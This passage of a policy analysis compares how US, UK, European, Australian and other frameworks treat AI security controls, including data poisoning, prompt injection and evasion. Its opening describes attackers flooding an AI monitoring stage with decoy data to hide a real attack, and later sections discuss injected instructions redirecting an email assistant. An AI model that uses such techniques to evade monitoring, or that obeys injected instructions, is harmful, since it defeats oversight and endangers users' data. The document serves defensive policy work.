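Attackers can target the monitoring stage itself, a problem that few other frameworks mention. They can flood a system with useless data or send queries designed to make monitoring use more resources. Real attacks are already hard to find among false alarms, and an attacker could hide one completely by sending another 100,000 documents that the detector tends to flag.

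#### Authorising a model

The department treats the AI model separately from the infrastructure that hosts it. The infrastructure needs its own authorisation. The model needs an assessment, and the results go into the infrastructure's authorisation package along with test results and details of where the model came from. The main change in version 2 was to list which controls to consider for models as well as for infrastructure.

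This lets an organisation add a model to an approved system, typically without a new authorisation unless the risk changes. The authorising official makes the final decision. The change in risk can be difficult to judge for an email assistant, because replacing its model changes none of its permissions, but models differ widely in how well they resist injected instructions. The official should therefore ask for injection tests of the whole assistant with the new model installed. The department also requires a scan for known software vulnerabilities, but that wouldn't reveal a difference in resistance to injection.

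The department published version 1 of the guide in July 2024 and version 2 a year later. In September 2025, the Department of War (2025), as the department now calls itself, announced a new five-phase approach to cybersecurity risk, but the guide builds on the older process. The department still listed the guide in its online library in July 2026. The National Security Agency's separate guidance on deploying AI and on AI data is advisory.

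### What the defence act adds

Congress has asked for something firmer. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025, contains two sections on AI security.

Section 1512 requires a policy for all AI and machine-learning systems that the department uses. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the policy must address data poisoning, jailbreaks, counterfeit parts and unauthorised access, among other risks. It must also extend or augment existing cybersecurity frameworks, so Congress is taking the same general approach as NIST. GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* gives a deadline of 180 days, which would be mid-June 2026. A machine-written summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws, also lists a report on threats and protective measures due by 31 August (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*).

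Section 1513 orders a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI the department buys. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) notes that the department must weigh the costs of security requirements against their benefits. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that, to apply the framework to contractors, the department must write it into its procurement rules and into the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, its existing programme for checking contractors' security.

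A system owner in the department can decide that a control in the tailoring guide isn't feasible and record the reason. A contractor has much less freedom once the same control is a condition of the contract. The wording then matters more, because the two sides may dispute whether the contractor complied. "Protect the model against data poisoning" would be a poor contract term, since neither side could prove that a large dataset was clean. A better term would be "Record the source and hash of every training dataset", because both sides could check whether the contractor had done it.

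Congress also revisits these rules every year. The House Armed Services Committee's draft for the fiscal 2027 act proposes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. The reporting programme could give people writing future controls better evidence about which attacks actually happen.

### From a British code to a European standard

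The UK government published its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025, partly to provide a starting point for an international standard. The government argues that AI needs its own code because of risks such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. The Pentagon instead added advice to an existing process.

The European standards body ETSI turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025 and a full European standard, EN 304 223, that December. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* notes that the standard also builds on earlier guidelines from British and American cybersecurity agencies. The standard's definition of end users still refers to expectations set by "the voluntary Code".

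ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) has 13 principles grouped into five lifecycle phases. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* counted 72 detailed items in the April specification, and the December standard has the same number. "Shall" marks a requirement for anyone claiming to follow the standard, and "should" marks a recommendation.

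| Phase | Provisions | With "shall" | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 26 | 18 | Grant the system only the permissions it needs |
| Development | 31 | 22 | Document the origin of public training data |
| Deployment | 5 | 4 | Tell users how the system uses their data |
| Maintenance | 8 | 3 | Log system and user actions |
| End of life | 2 | 2 | Delete data and configuration details securely |

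Almost four-fifths of ETSI's provisions fall under design and development. ETSI puts plans for incident management and disaster recovery under development, when an organisation ought to write them, so a SOC manager who looked only under maintenance would miss them.

The maintenance phase also has the weakest wording. Operators are required ("shall") to keep logs but only advised ("should") to analyse them for anomalies, so a company could meet every monitoring requirement without anyone reading the logs. Similarly, operators are required to tailor their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI, but only advised to make sure that they can restore a known good state.

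#### How the standard deals with the four attacks

ETSI's best provisions concern data poisoning. It accepts that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, and requires them to document how they obtained public data. It also recommends recording each page's web address and download time. If researchers later report that an attacker took over a website on 1 March, a developer with those records can check whether it downloaded its copy before or after the takeover. Without the download times, the developer would know only that its training data included the site. The required documentation is therefore much less useful without the recommended details.

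ETSI mentions indirect prompt injection only in the introduction and does not name direct injection or evasion. Its general provisions partly cover all three attacks. Limiting the system's permissions reduces the damage from an indirect injection. Limiting how often outsiders can query a model makes evasion harder, although ETSI presents this as protection against copying and poisoning. ETSI says developers should check that a model's outputs don't give users "unintended influence over the system", which describes direct injection fairly well.

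One provision would cover all four attacks but is too ambitious to assess. It requires developers and operators to ensure that AI systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks". Even the most robust image classifiers would fail this requirement if it were read literally. ETSI acknowledges elsewhere that a higher level of risk will remain after an organisation applies its controls. An assessor would need to know which attacks the system should withstand, and how often. These limits would fit best in TS 104 216, ETSI's companion document on assessing conformance.

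National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Adoption doesn't oblige companies to follow the standard, although a law or contract can. The UK government's *AI cyber security code of practice* (2025) says the government will update the code to match ETSI's text, but the code's web page listed no revision as of May 2026.

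### Germany, Canada and Singapore

Countries share some advice on AI security even where their national manuals differ. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, which also maintains the country's baseline protection scheme, published a guide to AI security concerns in 2023. ETSI cites the guide under four of the 13 principles, including those on secure design and monitoring. Canada's general control catalogue is closely based on SP 800-53, so a Canadian team can reuse much of a mapping from prompt injection to AC-4 and AC-6. Singapore has separate guidelines on securing AI systems. Canada and Singapore also joined the March 2026 supply-chain guidance, so their security teams get the same advice on poisoned data as teams in Australia and New Zealand.

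### The texts compared

| Text | Own controls for AI | Binding? | Attacks named | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's manual | Yes, numbered | Advice, but a 2026 advisory told government agencies to implement it | Poisoning, direct and indirect injection | About every three months |
| New Zealand's manual | No AI topic | MUST controls need a waiver or exception if unmet | None in its list of topics | March and September 2024, May 2025 |
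| Pentagon guide | No, selects existing ones | Choice of controls is flexible, authorisation is compulsory | Poisoning, evasion, "injection attacks" | July 2024, July 2025 |
| US defence act, fiscal 2026 | Orders a policy and a framework | On the department, and on contractors through procurement rules | Poisoning and jailbreaks, for the policy | A new act each year |
| UK code | Yes, in a separate code | Voluntary | Poisoning, indirect injection | January 2025 |
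| EN 304 223 | Yes, numbered provisions | Only where a law, contract or claim of conformance applies | Poisoning, with indirect injection in the introduction | April and December 2025 |

Only the Pentagon lists evasion by name, although researchers have studied it longer than any other attack on deployed models. Indirect prompt injection appears in the Australian manual and the two European texts, but only the Australian manual has a control specifically for it.

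### Controls in the manual, or guidance beside it

Putting AI controls in the central manual helps mainly because assessors will ask about them. Suppose an agency's email assistant can read outside messages and forward documents. An Australian assessor can check it against the manual's controls on agents. If the agency has done nothing about retrieved text, the assessor records a gap under a specific control number.

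In New Zealand, an assessor could examine the same assistant's access and logging under the general controls. The agency could meet the requirements for both without ever considering indirect injection. The joint guidance might have alerted the agency to AI risks, but it is advisory, so the agency doesn't need a waiver to ignore it. The American defence process falls somewhere between the two, because the system needs authorisation and its plan must explain any departures from the usual controls. Whether anyone considers injection depends on how the team interprets two words in a list of 23 threats.

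A control's wording matters more than its location. ETSI's standard is not part of any national security manual, but some of its provisions are easy to test. For example, it requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes for the model components they release, which an assessor can check in minutes. Australia's manual, by contrast, includes a requirement that no current model can fully meet. Separate guidance also has more room than a one-sentence control to explain an attack. A developer who has never heard of a backdoor will learn more from several pages on the AI supply chain than from a recommendation to verify training data.

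An agency can publish separate guidance on new attacks quickly because it doesn't have to revise a whole manual, but nobody has to update that guidance afterwards. So far, the manual with a fixed revision schedule has been updated more often. Australia has revised its AI controls repeatedly since June 2024, while the Pentagon took a year to revise its guide and the British code went at least 15 months without a listed revision.

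Formal standards are even slower. ETSI published its specification in April 2025, and the deadline for national adoption of the resulting standard came 17 months later. MITRE ATLAS gained dozens of techniques in that time. ETSI could add a provision on indirect injection in a future version, but approval alone took three months for the current one.

Frequent changes to Australia's manual also have drawbacks. Two suppliers assessed against different editions may have met different requirements, yet a buyer may think their reports are equally current. Contractors bidding for defence work need requirements to stay the same long enough to build and price a system.

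The Pentagon's arrangement could reduce this conflict because it keeps the controls in one document and the list of attacks in a separate guide. The department can revise the guide without changing any control that an assessor has already tested. The arrangement would work much better if the guide listed the relevant controls beside each attack. The next version could then list indirect prompt injection with AC-4 and AC-6, and a contractor that had already implemented both would know which settings to test again.
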